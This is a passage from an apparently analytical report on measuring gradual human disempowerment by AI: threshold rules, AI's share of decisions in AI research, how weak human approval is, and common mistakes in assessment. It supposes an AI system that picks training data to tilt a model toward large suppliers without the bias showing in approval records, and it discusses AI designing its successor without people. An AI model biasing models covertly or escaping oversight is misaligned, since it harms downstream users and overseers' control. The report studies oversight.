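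Measurement errors make both rules worse. If each of the four readings has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly showing a crossed threshold, the weakest-safeguard rule gives a false alarm 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If society has crossed all four thresholds and each reading has an independent 80 percent chance of detecting it, the all-four rule raises the alarm only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). The all-four rule would also miss Christiano's sudden breakdown, which requires crossing only the reversibility threshold.

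A better rule is to check which scenario has had all its required thresholds crossed. Gradual disempowerment requires crossing the thresholds for economic share and approval. Stock trading is past both for individual trades, but the economic-share threshold concerns sectors that make up most of the economy, and trading is only a small part of it. The same measurements would therefore be alarming in manufacturing, health care and government at once.

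The slow loss of steering requires that people routinely approve what AI proposes and don't understand the basis for it. AI research probably already meets both conditions for routine agent actions, so the verdict depends on major decisions, such as whether to release a model. The assessor needs to examine those next. If the people who approve a release understand the evidence and sometimes refuse, they can still steer. If they only sign what AI has summarised for them, both conditions are also met for major decisions within the companies that build AI.

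Its weakness is that all five stories could be wrong, or there could be a sixth path. A single crossed threshold should therefore prompt a closer look, but it should not be reported as disempowerment.

### Whether AI research should count for more

AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so a measure weighted by economic value would give it almost no weight. The argument for giving it more is that many other sectors use its products. Suppose an AI system running experiments chooses training data that makes a model slightly prefer large suppliers. Every hospital group whose purchasing software runs on that model would then get shortlists tilted toward large suppliers, and its own approval records would not show the change.

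Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds the longer-term reason that the trend, if it continues far enough, could lead to an AI system that designs its own successor without people. The company says it has not reached that point and that doing so is not inevitable. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some observers who fear that people will become less able to understand and control AI, and others who see using AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

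Giving AI research extra weight is a poor way to express the concern, however. If AI settles about 0.6 percent of decisions in the rest of the economy and 26 percent in AI research, no weight could bring the average to one half, and reaching one quarter would require giving AI research about 96 percent of the total weight. Whoever chose the weight could also set the average anywhere between those two figures.

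It makes more sense to report AI research separately and hold it to stricter markers, because a mistake there can spread to every other sector before anyone notices. The marker for economic share would be one quarter instead of one half, and the marker for approval would require people to stop at least three quarters of bad decisions.

### The verdicts at other markers

The next table tests the readings that have a number, or a reasonable guess at one.

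| Reading | One quarter | One half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading: machines settle 60 to 80% of volume | Crossed | Crossed | Unclear |
| Trading: people stop almost no bad individual trades | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| AI research: Claude settles at most about 26% of work | Possibly crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| AI research: people stop perhaps 14% of bad routine actions | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

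The table omits opacity because no one has measured the share of cases that overseers understand in time. It also omits reversibility, whose marker applies across many functions rather than to a single sector.

The choice of marker therefore matters most for AI's economic share in AI research. With the marker at one quarter, the verdict is about as uncertain as it could be. If only one in 20 of the level 4 ratings were too generous, Claude would lead 24.7 percent, which is below the marker. The reading would also fall below the marker if people kept the final decision on even a small part of what Claude leads, which they almost certainly do. AI research had most likely not crossed even the stricter marker by August 2026, but the result is so close that the assessment should be repeated every few months.

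### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to treat the amount of work AI does as authority. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so AI supplied about 76 percent of the hours. If that share measured authority, it would be past every marker. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

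Staff estimates can also mislead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive with it, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR's central estimate was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. Both could be true, because faster individual work creates bottlenecks elsewhere, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey and for neglecting the possibility of research speeding up substantially before full automation.

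Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores can also mislead, because they may not reflect real-world automation. They propose metrics that include the share of research spending that goes to capital and whether oversight keeps pace.

When an estimate is close to a threshold, an assessor should publish the number and its range along with the verdict, because the verdict alone can hide how close the estimate is. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from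 the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Finally, a system with a good record can still have a fault that has yet to cause harm. By July 31, 2012, Knight's eighth server already held the wrong code. Someone could have found the problem that evening by comparing the eight servers, but not by looking at the company's trading history.
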